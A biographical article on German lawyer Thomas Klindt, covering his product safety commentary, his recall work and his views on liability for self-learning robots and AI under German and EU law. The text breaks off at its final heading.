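# Thomas Klindt: German product safety lawyer and writer on liability for robots and AI

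## Klindt's career and the two fields of law he works in

Thomas Klindt is a German lawyer who advises companies whose products are unsafe or defective. He is a partner at the law firm Noerr in Munich and an honorary professor at the University of Bayreuth. He edits a standard legal commentary on the German Product Safety Act (Produktsicherheitsgesetz, ProdSG), a book that explains the statute section by section for courts and lawyers. He has worked for the Industrie 4.0 platform, in which German ministries and companies work on networked manufacturing.

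Product lawyers deal with AI because much of it reaches people inside products such as cars and factory robots. Legislators have also begun to treat AI itself as a product. *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the German medical technology association BVMed, describes the government's February 2026 bill for a new Product Liability Act (Produkthaftungsgesetz, ProdHaftG). The bill applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and its definition of a product expressly includes software, from firmware and operating systems to AI systems. The definition also covers design files for 3D printers and milling machines, but not the mere content of digital files, such as e-books or plain source code.

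The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes many of its procedures from the rules for physical goods. The provider of a high-risk AI system must declare in writing that the system meets the legal requirements, much as a lift manufacturer does. Public authorities can check the declaration and take the system off the market.

### Product safety law and product liability law

If a company sells a garden shredder whose blades keep turning for a few seconds after the user opens the lid, and a buyer loses a fingertip, two bodies of law apply to the machine.

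Product safety law is public law. It sets the conditions for selling a product and lets authorities act against unsafe ones. The market surveillance authority, the public office that checks goods on sale, assesses whether the shredder endangers its users. If so, the authority can halt sales and order a recall of every shredder already sold, including those that never hurt anyone. These measures do not compensate the injured buyer.

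To recover medical bills and lost earnings, the buyer needs product liability law, the private law on who pays when a defective product causes harm. German law allows a claim under section 823 of the Civil Code (BGB) if the manufacturer acted with intent or negligence. It also allows a claim under the ProdHaftG, which implements the EU's Product Liability Directive. Liability under that act is strict, so the buyer has to show the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not fault.

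Ruth Janal, a law professor at Bayreuth, says in *Produkt- und Produzentenhaftung*, her lecture slides on the subject, that product safety law works beforehand and product liability law afterwards. "Beforehand" has to mean before the injury, since a recall comes well after the sale. Janal also notes that a manufacturer who has met all the safety requirements may still be liable. Technical standards, the detailed specifications that engineers and industry bodies write, carry great weight in product safety law, whereas a court in a liability case may take them into account. So the shredder could meet the standard for lid switches and a civil court could still find it defective. If a shredder breaks the safety rules but has injured nobody, an authority can act, but no one has a claim for injury.

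The public side of this law grew out of accidents. Janal's slides on product safety law, *Produktsicherheit*, give the example of a steam boiler that exploded in Mannheim in 1865. A society for the supervision and insurance of steam boilers followed in 1866, a forerunner of today's TÜV inspection companies, and in 1869 the trade code made boilers subject to official approval. The society's name covered both inspection and payment for damage, which German law later developed in separate statutes. Administrative courts now hear a manufacturer's challenge to a recall order, while civil courts hear an injured buyer's claim.

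It is practical for one lawyer to handle both product safety and product liability law, because what a manufacturer tells an authority about a dangerous product can also affect an injured buyer's claim. If the manufacturer plays down the danger, the authority may order harsher measures, but if it describes the danger fully, it may give the buyer evidence for a lawsuit.

### From Münster to Noerr

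Klindt, who holds a doctorate, studied law at the University of Münster and joined Noerr in 2005, according to the firm. Its outline of his career lists no earlier employer and dates his specialisation in administrative law to 2003. *Prof. Dr. Thomas Klindt*, a speaker's page from the Berlin legal publisher Lexxion, gives his formal title as *Fachanwalt für Verwaltungsrecht*. German bar chambers award that title to lawyers who prove special knowledge and enough casework in a field. His certified specialism is therefore in public law, which involves dealings with authorities, but the directories that rank lawyers mostly list him under product liability.

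He was still at Noerr in 2026. Best Lawyers' directory entry *Thomas Klindt*, online in June 2026, lists it as his current firm, and Lexxion describes him as a partner there.

His closest colleague is Arun Kapoor, who studied at Bayreuth, took a doctorate in Munich and joined Noerr in 2007. The firm describes him as representing industrial clients in liability disputes and in proceedings before German and European authorities, the same two fields as Klindt. Legal 500's *Thomas Klindt*, a directory profile from 2023 or 2024, lists the two as joint leaders of the product liability practice and highlights Klindt's experience with cross-border recalls in the medical sector. By May 2026 Legal 500 listed Klindt, Kapoor and Evelyn Schulz, a specialist in food and pharmaceutical law, as joint leaders of the firm's food and consumer goods team. Its 2026 entry for compliance, the work of making sure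 a company obeys the law, names other partners as leaders and lists Klindt among the further key lawyers.

### What a recall involves

Noerr's description of Klindt's work lists recalls first, along with the related notifications to market surveillance authorities. European product safety law requires manufacturers to tell the authorities without delay when they learn that one of their consumer products is dangerous. The lawyer therefore first helps decide, often with little information, whether the product is dangerous in the legal sense. Engineers estimate how often the fault occurs and how badly it could hurt someone. The company then has to decide whether to change future production, warn the public, stop sales or carry out a full recall, and defend that choice to the authority. If the product is sold in several countries, several authorities are involved, and they may disagree.

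Noerr's *Product Liability & Product Compliance* gives examples from the car industry. In one matter, the firm represented a group's German and European companies in worldwide recalls and in investigations by vehicle safety authorities after exploding airbag generators had killed and injured people. In another, it helped a car manufacturer that had recalled vehicles with faulty brakes to recover the cost from the supplier of the defective part. The second type of dispute is again a matter of private law, this time between two companies, and the sums can be large because the supplier of a cheap part may have to pay for the recall of an expensive car.

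Cases before authorities do not always end in a recall. According to Legal 500's 2026 entry, Klindt's team represented the sports retailer Intersport before several European authorities over complaints about its own-brand products, and advised the shoe retailer Deichmann on similar complaints from German and European market surveillance authorities.

### A lawyer for industry

The clients that Legal 500 lists for the product liability practice are companies, including Procter & Gamble, the car builder Magna Steyr, the online retailer Zalando and the insurer AXA France. The 2026 list for consumer goods adds the chainsaw maker Stihl and the trade association Toy Industries of Europe. Neither list includes an injured person or a consumer group. The lists show that the team usually represents businesses in product disputes, though Klindt himself may not have acted for every client named.

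The author's note to a column by Klindt in the business law journal *Betriebs-Berater* calls him an *Industrieanwalt*, a lawyer for industry. In the column, *Kaufst Du noch oder reparierst Du schon*, Klindt (2022) attacked the plan for a "right to repair", under which sellers and manufacturers would have to keep appliances working or repairable for longer than the ordinary warranty period. He called planned obsolescence, the general theory that manufacturers build appliances to fail early, a modern myth. He wrote that industrial clients mostly burst out laughing when he mentions it, because they firmly plan on making a profit from spare parts.

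The laughter is weak evidence, since it comes from the people under suspicion. The point about profit is stronger, but it only applies to manufacturers that sell spare parts. It doesn't apply to the case that opens the column, in which a customer finds that parts are no longer available.

His legal objections to a general right to repair are more careful. Consumers usually buy from a dealer and have no contract with the manufacturer, so stricter warranty duties would affect only the dealer. To reach the manufacturer, legislators would have to force it to enter into contracts for parts and repair instructions. German law mainly allows this where one side has great power over the other, as with monopolies, and Klindt did not think consumers deciding whether to repair or replace a washing machine were that helpless. A public-law duty would avoid the contract problem, but he thought authorities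 could hardly enforce it. He also doubted the right's benefit, because a repair can cost as much as a new appliance, the new one may use less electricity, and a right that consumers are free to ignore does not reliably reduce waste. He argued that lawyers can hardly define a minimum lifetime or repairability precisely, and concluded that politicians should drop the idea of a general right.

In 2024 the EU nevertheless adopted Directive (EU) 2024/1799, which obliges manufacturers to repair certain goods at the consumer's request. This is close to the compulsion Klindt had warned against. The directive partly addresses his complaint about definition, because the duty covers only goods for which other EU rules already set repair requirements, such as washing machines and mobile phones. It is therefore easier to reconcile with his objection to a *general* right than with his objection to compulsion.

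The worry in the column is that a new rule makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault and for longer than before. The column is not about AI, but the same worry arises for software that a manufacturer keeps updating after the sale.

### Award, journals and rankings

In 2008 the *Financial Times* named Klindt European Legal Innovator of the Year in its Innovative Lawyers Awards. Noerr quotes the jury as choosing him because "he has contributed to changing the attitude to compliance in Germany". Compliance concerns how companies organise themselves to obey the law. Klindt chairs the annual Compliance Day conference with his Noerr colleague Torsten Fett and co-edits the *Corporate Compliance Zeitschrift* (CCZ).

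Klindt also co-edits the journals *StoffR*, on the law of hazardous substances; *Recht Automobil Wirtschaft* (RAW), on the car industry; and *Zeitschrift für Product Compliance* (ZfPC). He sits on the editorial advisory board of *InTeR*, a journal on innovation and technology law, and reports from abroad for the *Australian Product Liability Reporter*. He formerly chaired the product liability and product safety practice group of Lex Mundi, an international network of independent law firms, and now holds the title of Global Chair Emeritus there.

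Best Lawyers has included him every year or so since 2009, and its 2026 entry names product liability litigation among his fields.

The other rankings that Noerr cites are older. They are the 2021/2022 *JUVE Handbuch*, which quotes an opinion that he is better than anyone else in product safety law, and the 2021 editions of Legal 500, Who's Who Legal and Kanzleimonitor. Legal 500's 2026 *Product liability* page lists Isabel Jakobs as the Noerr lawyer among its "leading partners". Such rankings rest largely on what clients and other lawyers think, so they are evidence of his reputation, not of whether his legal arguments are right.

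### The Bayreuth professorship

Thomas Klindt is an honorary professor (*Honorarprofessor*) at Universität Bayreuth, according to the university's pages *RA Prof. Dr. Thomas Klindt, Partner Noerr LLP* and *Honorarprofessoren und Lehrbeauftragte*. German universities award this title to people who teach alongside a main career elsewhere, and it does not give them a chair of their own. Klindt belongs to Martin Schmidt-Kessel's chair for consumer law, private law and comparative law. His law firm, Noerr, also places the professorship in Bayreuth and names his subject as European product and technology law.

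Klindt has taught at the University of Bayreuth since 2017 at the latest. Schmidt-Kessel (2017), in *Produktrecht*, announced a two-day block course on product law under Klindt's name for that November, and announced it again a year later (Schmidt-Kessel, 2018, *Produktrecht*). The course was still running in the winter semester of 2025/26, according to the university's *Ankündigung der Blockveranstaltung „Produktrecht“ RA Prof. Dr. Thomas Klindt WiSe 2025/26*.

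Klindt went further into AI in a seminar he held in Munich on 13 and 14 July 2023. In *EU-Recht im digitalen Wandel*, Klindt (2023) offered students eleven topics on four EU drafts then under negotiation. Five topics concerned liability, including cloud software under the draft Product Liability Directive and the rules on who has to prove what. The other six concerned product safety law in a broad sense. Four of these were about the draft AI Act, covering its definitions, the declaration of conformity, the limits of market surveillance and the ethics of its risk levels. One of the remaining two was whether a cybersecurity problem can count as a safety problem for which the manufacturer is responsible. If it can, a security hole could lead to a recall.

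Only two of the eleven seminar titles contained the phrase "critical look", and both concerned disclosure of evidence, in which a court orders one party to give relevant documents to the other. One covered disclosure under the draft Product Liability Directive, and the other covered it under a separate draft directive on AI liability. A lawyer for manufacturers has good reason to examine disclosure closely because it can give an injured person access to a manufacturer's internal files, though a seminar title doesn't prove the teacher's opinion. The EU adopted three of the four drafts in 2024, and the Commission withdrew the fourth, the AI liability directive, in 2025.

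The publisher Lexxion also lists Klindt as a speaker at "Responsible Defence AI", an event in Vienna on European regulation and the legal consequences of military AI. An earlier version of Lexxion's page listed the dates as 10 and 11 September 2026, but the event has since been moved to 22 and 23 February 2027. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the product rules he usually works with cover only part of military AI.

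## The commentary on the German Product Safety Act

Klindt edits a commentary on the Product Safety Act (ProdSG) for the Munich publisher C.H. Beck. German statutes tend to be short and general. The ProdSG, for example, forbids the sale of products that endanger people but doesn't list what makes a drill or a crane dangerous. A commentary supplies that detail by explaining each term, collecting the court decisions on it and taking a position where courts or scholars disagree. Judges don't have to follow commentaries, but they cite them in rulings and lawyers cite them in briefs, so a company has a better case if a leading commentary supports its position.

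Thomas Wilrich, a lawyer in Munich, makes typical use of Klindt's commentary in *Die Produktanforderungen (§ 3 ProdSG)*, a chapter of his 2021 book on the act, published by VDE Verlag. He argues that a perfectly safe product may still be illegal to sell if its CE marking is wrong, and cites a sentence in the commentary saying that conformity with EU rules is more than technical safety. His footnote, "Wende, in: Klindt, ProdSG, 3. Aufl. 2021, § 8 Rn. 40", refers to a passage by Susanne Wende in the third edition, which Klindt edited, at margin number 40 of the comments on section 8.

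A view cited from "Klindt, ProdSG" may therefore be another contributor's. Wende, for example, wrote on section 8, which lets federal ministries issue detailed ordinances for particular kinds of product. Lawyers would cite a passage by Klindt himself as "Klindt, in: Klindt".

The momox books entry for the second edition, *Produktsicherheitsgesetz (ProdSG)*, lists Wende, Arun Kapoor, Simon Menz and Carsten Schucht as co-authors, all of them lawyers at Noerr. According to the entry, the intended readers include judges, ministries and market surveillance authorities. Officials may therefore look up their own powers in a book by lawyers who defend companies against them. This is not unusual, since practising lawyers write many German commentaries, but it is a good reason to check a second commentary on points where companies and authorities disagree.

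### The statute and the editions

In the late 1990s Germany had two product safety acts: the device safety act (Gerätesicherheitsgesetz), one of the country's oldest product laws, and the first Product Safety Act, which dated from 1997. The Bundestag merged them in May 2004 into the Geräte- und Produktsicherheitsgesetz (GPSG). Wilrich recounts in the preface to his book for VDE Verlag that the GPSG lasted little more than seven years. The ProdSG replaced it on 1 December 2011, mainly because of the EU's New Legislative Framework, a common set of definitions and procedures for product rules. The framework required so many changes that legislators preferred a new text to an amendment, according to the introduction to an earlier VDE Verlag book on the act.

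In July 2021 the Bundestag re-enacted the ProdSG with new section numbers. The same package, which the standards institute DIN lists as *Gesetz zur Anpassung des Produktsicherheitsgesetzes* (2021), put installations that need regular inspection into a separate act. This moved steam boilers, with which German product safety law began in the 1860s, out of the ProdSG.

The second edition of Klindt's commentary came out on 20 November 2014 and has 965 pages. The third, from 2021, has more than 1,040. Since the ProdSG was only three years old when the second edition appeared, the first edition presumably explained the GPSG of 2004. The subject index of the third edition, *Produktsicherheitsgesetz ProdSG* (Klindt, 2021), still lists the toy rules as "2. GPSGV", the name of an ordinance under the 2004 act.

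The third edition, the latest known, explains a version of the act that the Bundestag replaced in 2021, the year the edition came out. Its index lists fines at section 39 and criminal offences at section 40, as in the act of 2011, whereas the 2021 version ended at section 29. Wilrich was already citing the edition in a book whose preface dates from July 2021, and the new version of the act is dated 27 July 2021. Much of the substance survived, but a reader in 2026 has to convert the section numbers and look up the powers of authorities in other laws.

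### A robot arm under the act

Suppose a company sells a foundry a robot cell in which an arm lifts castings onto a conveyor behind a fence. A light curtain, a row of beams across the opening in the fence, signals the control software to stop the arm when someone walks through.

The ProdSG covers the robot cell if it is a product, which the act defines as an object made by a manufacturing process. *Gesetz zur Änderung des Produktsicherheitsgesetzes und weiterer produktsicherheitsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) contains the current wording, in force since 19 February 2026. Section 1 lists ten EU directives that the act implements, including those on machinery, toys, lifts and pressure equipment. The act also covers ready-to-use products without EU safety rules and contains the German provisions for enforcing EU law on consumer goods. The cell is a machine, and its installed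 software is part of it. A robot arm without a gripper or other tool usually counts as partly completed machinery and gets no CE mark. In that case, the company that assembles the cell is the manufacturer of the whole.

Under the safety requirement in Section 3, a machine must meet the detailed requirements of the Machinery Directive, which a German ordinance makes binding, and must not endanger people when they use it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Foreseeable use includes uses the manufacturer did not intend but could reasonably expect. For example, foundry workers will sooner or later reach over the fence to free a jammed casting, so the company must plan for that with a higher fence or a safe way to release the part. Wilrich explains in a VDE Verlag chapter that the section forbids selling an unsafe machine but not building one, and that the ban applies even if no authority has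 issued an order.

It would be hard to prove from scratch that the cell is safe enough. Section 4 therefore lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The relevant standard for industrial robots is EN ISO 10218. If a company builds the cell to a harmonised standard, the authority must presume that the cell meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The authority can rebut this presumption only with evidence. The company may also choose another technical solution. According to an entry in Klindt's index, departing from a standard does not create a presumption that the product is unsafe, though the company then has to show by other means that the product complies. Section 5 provides a similar presumption for products outside the EU directives, based on standards that a national committee has selected. An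 authority that considers a standard too weak reports this to the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.

The company then puts the CE mark on the cell. The mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets EU requirements, and for most machines no outside body checks it first. The GS mark, short for *geprüfte Sicherheit* (tested safety), is voluntary. An approved testing body examines a sample and decides whether to award the mark. Since the 2026 amendment, only the body's own employees may make that decision.

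Suppose that after a software update, the arm sometimes keeps moving for half a second after a worker has broken the light beam. The market surveillance authority may hear of the fault from an accident report or the manufacturer, but it is less likely to find it on its own. The act's guideline is 0.5 samples per 1,000 inhabitants a year in each federal state, or roughly 42,000 for the whole country.

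Section 26 of the 2011 act set out the authority's powers. According to the index entries for that section, the authority could order a test or a warning label, ban sales, have the product withdrawn from dealers or recalled from users, seize and destroy it, and warn the public. Since July 2021 the authorities have drawn these powers mainly from the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation and an accompanying German act, but their range is much the same.

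The index also describes a recall as the last resort and has an entry on the priority of companies' voluntary measures. Both ideas suit the manufacturers whom the authors advise, but they also follow from the constitutional principle of proportionality, which binds every German authority. In the foundry, the authority would probably accept the arm standing idle until the manufacturer has installed corrected software. The ProdSG defines a recall as a measure to get a product back from its user, and the manufacturer can correct a robot cell's software without taking the cell back.

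### Software in the index

The third edition discusses software in its comments on section 2, which contains the definitions. The index lists software from margin number 164 and 3D printing at 160. The entry for data carriers, "as embodiment of a product", leads to the same passage as the entry for software. This suggests that the authors link software's status as a product to the disk or chip that holds it. That would fit a statute that defines a product as an object, but it would leave unclear whether downloaded software is a product.

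Embedded software, the kind that runs inside a machine, has its own margin number, 164a. German publishers add a letter when they insert a new paragraph without renumbering the old ones. Margin number 73a in the comments on section 1, for instance, concerns a medical devices regulation of 2017, which the second edition could not have covered. The passage on embedded software therefore probably dates from after 2014. The index lists no authors, so either Klindt or a colleague may have written the passage.

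The commentary's 21-page index has no entries for artificial intelligence, robots, networked products or cybersecurity. The index may omit brief mentions, such as any of robots in the comments on machinery. But it includes fire brigade boots and laser pointers, so a longer discussion of AI would probably have an entry.

A competing commentary, *Produkthaftungs- und Produktsicherheitsrecht*, has since filled the gap. For its second edition, the bookseller Schweitzer lists separate chapters on the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products, as well as commentary on the revised ProdSG. Klindt's book remains in use, and the publisher Nomos includes both in its online library for product compliance.

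### Consumer products since December 2024

The basic safety rules for consumer goods are now in the EU's General Product Safety Regulation rather than the ProdSG. The regulation has applied directly in every member state since 13 December 2024. It replaced a 2001 directive that the ProdSG had implemented, so the German act needed changes. The Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Produktsicherheitsgesetzes und weiterer produktsicherheitsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), was meant to delete the provisions that implemented the old directive and add procedures and penalties for the new regulation. The Bundestag passed the bill on 18 December 2025, more than a year after the regulation began to apply.

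The regulation uses the same method as the ProdSG. Manufacturers must analyse the risks, keep technical documents for ten years and sell only safe products. Article 6 covers new technology. It lists what to consider in judging safety, including, where the nature of the product requires it, protection against cyberattacks and functions that learn or change over time. A home robot that was safe when sold can therefore be legally unsafe because of what it may learn later.

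*Germany aligns product safety law with EU GPSR* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the German additions to the EU regulation. Safety information must be in German, and authorities can order online marketplaces to remove an offer of a dangerous product, block access to it or display a warning. Fines go up to €10,000, or €100,000 in serious cases such as a manufacturer's failure to correct a dangerous product, and can be higher if the company profited more than that from the violation. Anyone who persistently repeats certain intentional violations, or endangers someone's life or health by committing one, faces up to a year in prison. For a large manufacturer, €100,000 is little compared with the cost of a recall, and the government expected few cases under the new provisions. Orders to stop selling probably deter companies more than the fines do.

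### Learning machines and the AI Act

The foundry's robot cell will soon come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no period in which manufacturers can choose between them. One reason for the reform was the new risks from AI and autonomous robots, according to *Die neue Maschinen-VO (EU) 2023/1230* (2025), slides from the Sicherheitswissenschaftliches Kolloquium, a lecture series on safety science. The final text refers to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, but does not use the term "AI".

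Suppose the manufacturer replaces the light curtain with a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the arm when one comes near. The new regulation requires the risk assessment to cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and arise because the system is designed to change its behaviour. The arm may not go beyond its defined task and range of movement, even while the system is learning. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in advance. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard.

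The regulation thus permits learning as long as the results stay within limits that an engineer can set and test beforehand. This works well for reach and speed, which a separate, fixed controller can cap. Limits are harder to set and test for the camera system. If the camera system learns to overlook people in dark overalls, the arm can injure someone without leaving its permitted range.

Perhaps for this reason, the regulation requires an outside body to take part in assessing any learning system that performs a safety function, so manufacturers cannot certify such systems on their own. The requirement does not apply to software that only learns the fastest way to stack castings if a conventional system stops the arm.

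The foundry can take on the manufacturer's duties if it changes the cell or its software after the sale. This happens when the manufacturer did not plan for the change and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that the cell needs certain additional protection. The foundry must then have the cell assessed again. The rule does not cover learning that the manufacturer planned for, so the description of that learning in the technical documents matters a great deal.

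The AI Act applies the method to AI more widely. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that need an outside check, such as lifts, or if it serves a listed purpose, such as selecting job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, prepare technical documents, go through a conformity assessment and affix the CE mark. A system that meets harmonised standards is again presumed to comply.

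These duties were to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for AI in products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Machinery Regulation's rules on learning safety systems will therefore apply about eighteen months before the AI Act's duties for AI in products.

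## Who is liable when a robot acts on its own

An authority can order a dangerous robot off the market, but anyone the robot has already hurt needs compensation. German courts usually decide who must pay by asking who was careless. In 2015 and 2016, Klindt considered who is liable when no human chose the movement that caused the harm.

### From networked factories to robots

In 2015 Klindt and Peter Bräutigam, a fellow partner at Noerr, published an article in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, a leading German law weekly. Wendt and Oberländer (2016) cite the article in *Produkt- und Produzentenhaftung bei selbstständig veränderlichen Systemen*, a survey of liability for machines that adapt themselves. They cite it for the idea that such a machine in a sense produces the harmful event itself, and for a comparison with section 833 BGB, which makes animal keepers liable for harm their animals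 cause.

A legal opinion that the Federation of German Industries (BDI) had commissioned from Noerr followed in November 2015. Bräutigam and Klindt edited it, and Klindt contributed a chapter on product liability. Noerr and the BDI also surveyed the legal departments of German companies. The government-backed Industrie 4.0 platform had set up a working group on law in the summer of 2015, and Klindt led its subgroup on product liability and product safety.

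Judging by the dates of these publications, Klindt probably came to the subject of robots through his legal work for companies that build and run networked factories. In a May 2016 interview he mentioned the study and his role on the platform, but did not say how his interest in the subject began.

### The argument of the 2016 interview

In a short interview, *Professor Dr Thomas Klindt, Noerr LLP* (Robotics Law Journal, 2016), Klindt said that EU product liability law would produce reasonable results "at least for the near future", and that judges could develop it as technology changed. He expected trouble only from completely autonomous systems. He argued that personal liability always requires an act based on a human's conscious decision, and that this decision exists when a machine carries out algorithms made by people, however complex, but not when a system learns by itself. Some people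 therefore wanted to create an "ePerson", a legal status that would make the robot itself liable. Klindt objected that an ePerson would have no assets to pay damages with, and suggested looking at the liability of animal owners instead.

His colleague Bräutigam had sounded less calm six months earlier. *Digitale Wirtschaft benötigt europäischen Rechtsrahmen* (2015), a news report on the BDI study, quotes him as calling responsibility for damage by autonomous systems "completely open". His examples were cars in which nobody can intervene and self-learning industrial robots. He suggested extending the Haftpflichtgesetz, an act that makes operators of railways, power lines and pipelines liable without fault. Both men thought full autonomy would strain the law, but Bräutigam saw learning robots as a problem companies already faced.

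The BDI's position paper on data regulation, *Weniger ist mehr*, held that the existing liability rules would remain suitable, though it also called for an open discussion of how well they work. The federation's agreement adds little to Klindt's case, since it had paid for the Noerr study and speaks for companies that stricter rules would cost money. Support from Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, counts for more. His *Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme* (2017) argued that those who think product liability law cannot handle autonomous systems underestimate the law's capacity to develop.

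The premise about conscious decisions is harder to defend because, taken literally, it is wrong even for fault-based liability. Section 823 BGB covers negligence, which often involves no conscious decision. If an engineer forgets to test a robot's brakes, for example, the manufacturer may still have to pay. Courts require conduct that a person could have controlled, which can include a failure to act.

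The line between running an algorithm and learning is also less sharp than Klindt drew it. People write the learning procedure, choose the goal and the training data, and decide which limits the machine may not cross. Klindt seems to have thought so himself, since Wendt and Oberländer cite his chapter in the BDI study for the view that a self-adapting system always has a human component, because developers, manufacturers and operators work together on it. On that view, a court can assign the damage to whoever controls the relevant area of risk. This is hard to reconcile with the interview half a year later, though perhaps the format forced him to shorten the point. When a machine learns, its makers can foresee less of what it will do, and foreseeability matters a good deal for negligence.

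### A warehouse robot injures a visitor

A logistics company might use robots to carry shelves through a warehouse. Each robot learns from its own trips which aisles are usually empty, and drives faster there. After some months, one robot takes a blind corner at full speed because nobody has walked there for weeks. A customer auditing the stock steps round the corner, and the robot breaks her leg. No part of the robot has failed, and no engineer chose that speed for that corner.

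The auditor can sue the manufacturer under section 823. The courts divide a manufacturer's duties into four groups: design, production, instructions, and monitoring the product after the sale. Nothing went wrong in production here. On design, a court would ask whether a safer alternative was ready for series production when the manufacturer sold the robot, and a fixed speed limit at blind corners probably was. The manufacturer also had to explain in the instructions that the robot changes its behaviour and needs supervision. If other warehouses had reported near misses, the manufacturer had to respond to them.

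Once a product defect has caused harm, German courts generally help the injured person by expecting the manufacturer to prove that it did nothing wrong. The manufacturer's best defence would be that it could not foresee what the robot would learn. Wendt and Oberländer accept that a developer is not at fault for behaviour that was unforeseeable, for instance because it resulted from unusual use.

Whether the defence works depends on how specifically the manufacturer had to foresee the accident. A court would probably ask only whether this type of accident was foreseeable, since safety engineers plan for types of accident rather than individual ones. Any engineer could have predicted that a robot that speeds up in empty aisles would eventually encounter someone in one, even though nobody could have predicted the exact corner and day. The auditor could also sue the logistics company if it carelessly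 let visitors walk among the robots.

Her claim under the ProdHaftG depends on whether the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people may reasonably expect. This liability is strict and does not require a conscious human decision, so Klindt's premise does not apply to it.

Wagner's analysis limits this conclusion, because he points out that the concept of a defect includes the manufacturer's duties of care. For faulty designs and faulty instructions, German courts apply the same standard under the ProdHaftG as under section 823. The act goes further only for production faults, where the manufacturer is also liable for the single bad item that no amount of care would have prevented, and Wagner considers even this difference very small. Since the warehouse robot works as designed, its defect can only lie in the design or the instructions. The court will therefore still have to judge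 the engineers' work before the sale, but it will not look for a human decision behind the robot's last turn.

Under the ProdHaftG of 1989, which still covers products already on the market, the manufacturer can also argue that the robot had no defect when it was sold and learned the dangerous behaviour later. The auditor would answer that the robot could learn an unsafe speed from the start. The new Product Liability Directive deals expressly with products that keep learning after the sale.

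The manufacturer can also argue that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to detect the defect. Mayrhofer's Munich dissertation, *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (2023), concludes that this exception covers both the unknown and the merely feared risks of autonomous products. The exception would hardly help the manufacturer in the warehouse case, where the danger of speed was obvious, but it could apply if a robot learned something that no expert had thought possible. In that rare case, the injured person might get nothing under either law, and Klindt's worry about learning machines is justified.

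### When nobody can find the cause

The auditor may have trouble getting evidence. The robot's records would show how fast it was going and what its sensors detected, but the manufacturer or the logistics company holds them. In a German civil case, each side has to present its own facts. According to Wendt and Oberländer, the manufacturer must still hand over such data, and a refusal can count against it in court. They think networked machines may need a "black box" to store the data. Even this may not settle the matter if outside sabotage is involved or neither side had any influence on the data.

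The Industrie 4.0 platform dealt with such cases in its October 2016 paper *Industrie 4.0*, published by the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs (BMWi). The platform's lawyers found no gap in the law for damage that clearly comes from a defective product. If it is unclear whether the product or the networked equipment around it caused the harm, the injured person may not know whom to sue. The paper treats this problem as structurally no different from any other unexplained accident.

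They were less sure about accidents inside the factory. If a machine injures an employee, the statutory accident insurance pays, whether or not anyone finds the cause. The insurance does not cover outsiders, such as the paper's example of a customer on an audit. The lawyers wrote that the present law could fall short in such cases, and that anyone who saw a gap would have to consider cautiously extending the Haftpflichtgesetz. Bräutigam also suggested extending it.

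The subgroup on product liability saw no need "yet" for liability that requires neither fault nor proof of who caused the damage. But it expected that the question might arise for autonomous and self-learning products, and named the liability of vehicle keepers as a possible model. Klindt led the subgroup, and its position resembles his in the interview, but the paper lists 31 authors together without identifying who wrote what, so the passage should not be quoted as his. Most of the 31 worked for companies or trade associations, including Siemens, Volkswagen, the robot maker KUKA and the insurer HDI Global. The metalworkers' union IG Metall was represented, but no consumer organisation was, even though the gap the group identified concerns outsiders.

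### Pets, working animals and robots

Animals are an attractive comparison because they also act on their own. A keeper can train a dog and hold its lead but cannot predict everything it will do. If the dog bites someone, the keeper is liable, and nobody has to trace the bite to a human decision or treat the dog as a legal person.

The first sentence of section 833 BGB makes the keeper of an animal strictly liable if it injures someone or damages property. The second makes an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's profession, business or livelihood, such as a farmer's cattle. For these animals, the law presumes that the keeper was careless, but the keeper escapes liability by proving proper supervision or that the harm would have happened anyway. The legislature added this exception in 1908, largely for the benefit of farmers. Mayrhofer describes the danger from pets as, among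 other things, "unnecessary", which helps to explain why the exception does not cover them.

If section 833 were copied word for word, it would treat a warehouse robot like a farm animal rather than a pet, because the robot serves a business. The logistics company could avoid paying the auditor by showing that it had followed the manual, marked the walkways and checked the robots regularly. But the owner of a household robot that knocked over a guest would be strictly liable. This is an odd result, since companies can insure and spread the cost of accidents more easily than households can. Klindt did not say in the interview which of the two rules he had in mind. The 2015 article points towards the strict one. According to Wendt and Oberländer, it justifies strict liability on the ground that whoever lawfully runs a dangerous operation for their own benefit should also bear the damage it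 does to others.

The model also shifts attention from the manufacturer to the user. According to juraexamen.info, a website for German law students, a keeper is usually defined as the person who has control over the animal, pays for it in their own interest and bears the economic risk of losing it. Ownership is not decisive, so the keeper in the warehouse is normally the logistics company, even if it leases the robots. The manufacturer could be the keeper instead if it rents out the whole fleet, replaces broken robots at its own expense and uses updates to control what they learn.

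Klindt advises manufacturers, and a rule under which injured people claim from the keeper first would suit many of them, though less so if they ran such robots in their own factories. Klindt does not suggest in the interview that keeper liability should replace product liability, and in German law both can apply, as they do for cars. Having both would be best for the auditor, because she could claim from the logistics company without having to explain what went wrong inside the robot, and the company could try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

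The weakest point of the comparison with a dog is that a robot has a manufacturer, which can limit what it learns, test it before sale and correct a whole fleet overnight. If the keeper alone had to pay, the manufacturer would have less reason to prevent the next accident, although it is best able to do so. The vehicle keeper's liability, the model in the platform's paper, avoids some of these problems because it has no general exception for business use and German law combines it with compulsory insurance.

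### What became of the ePerson

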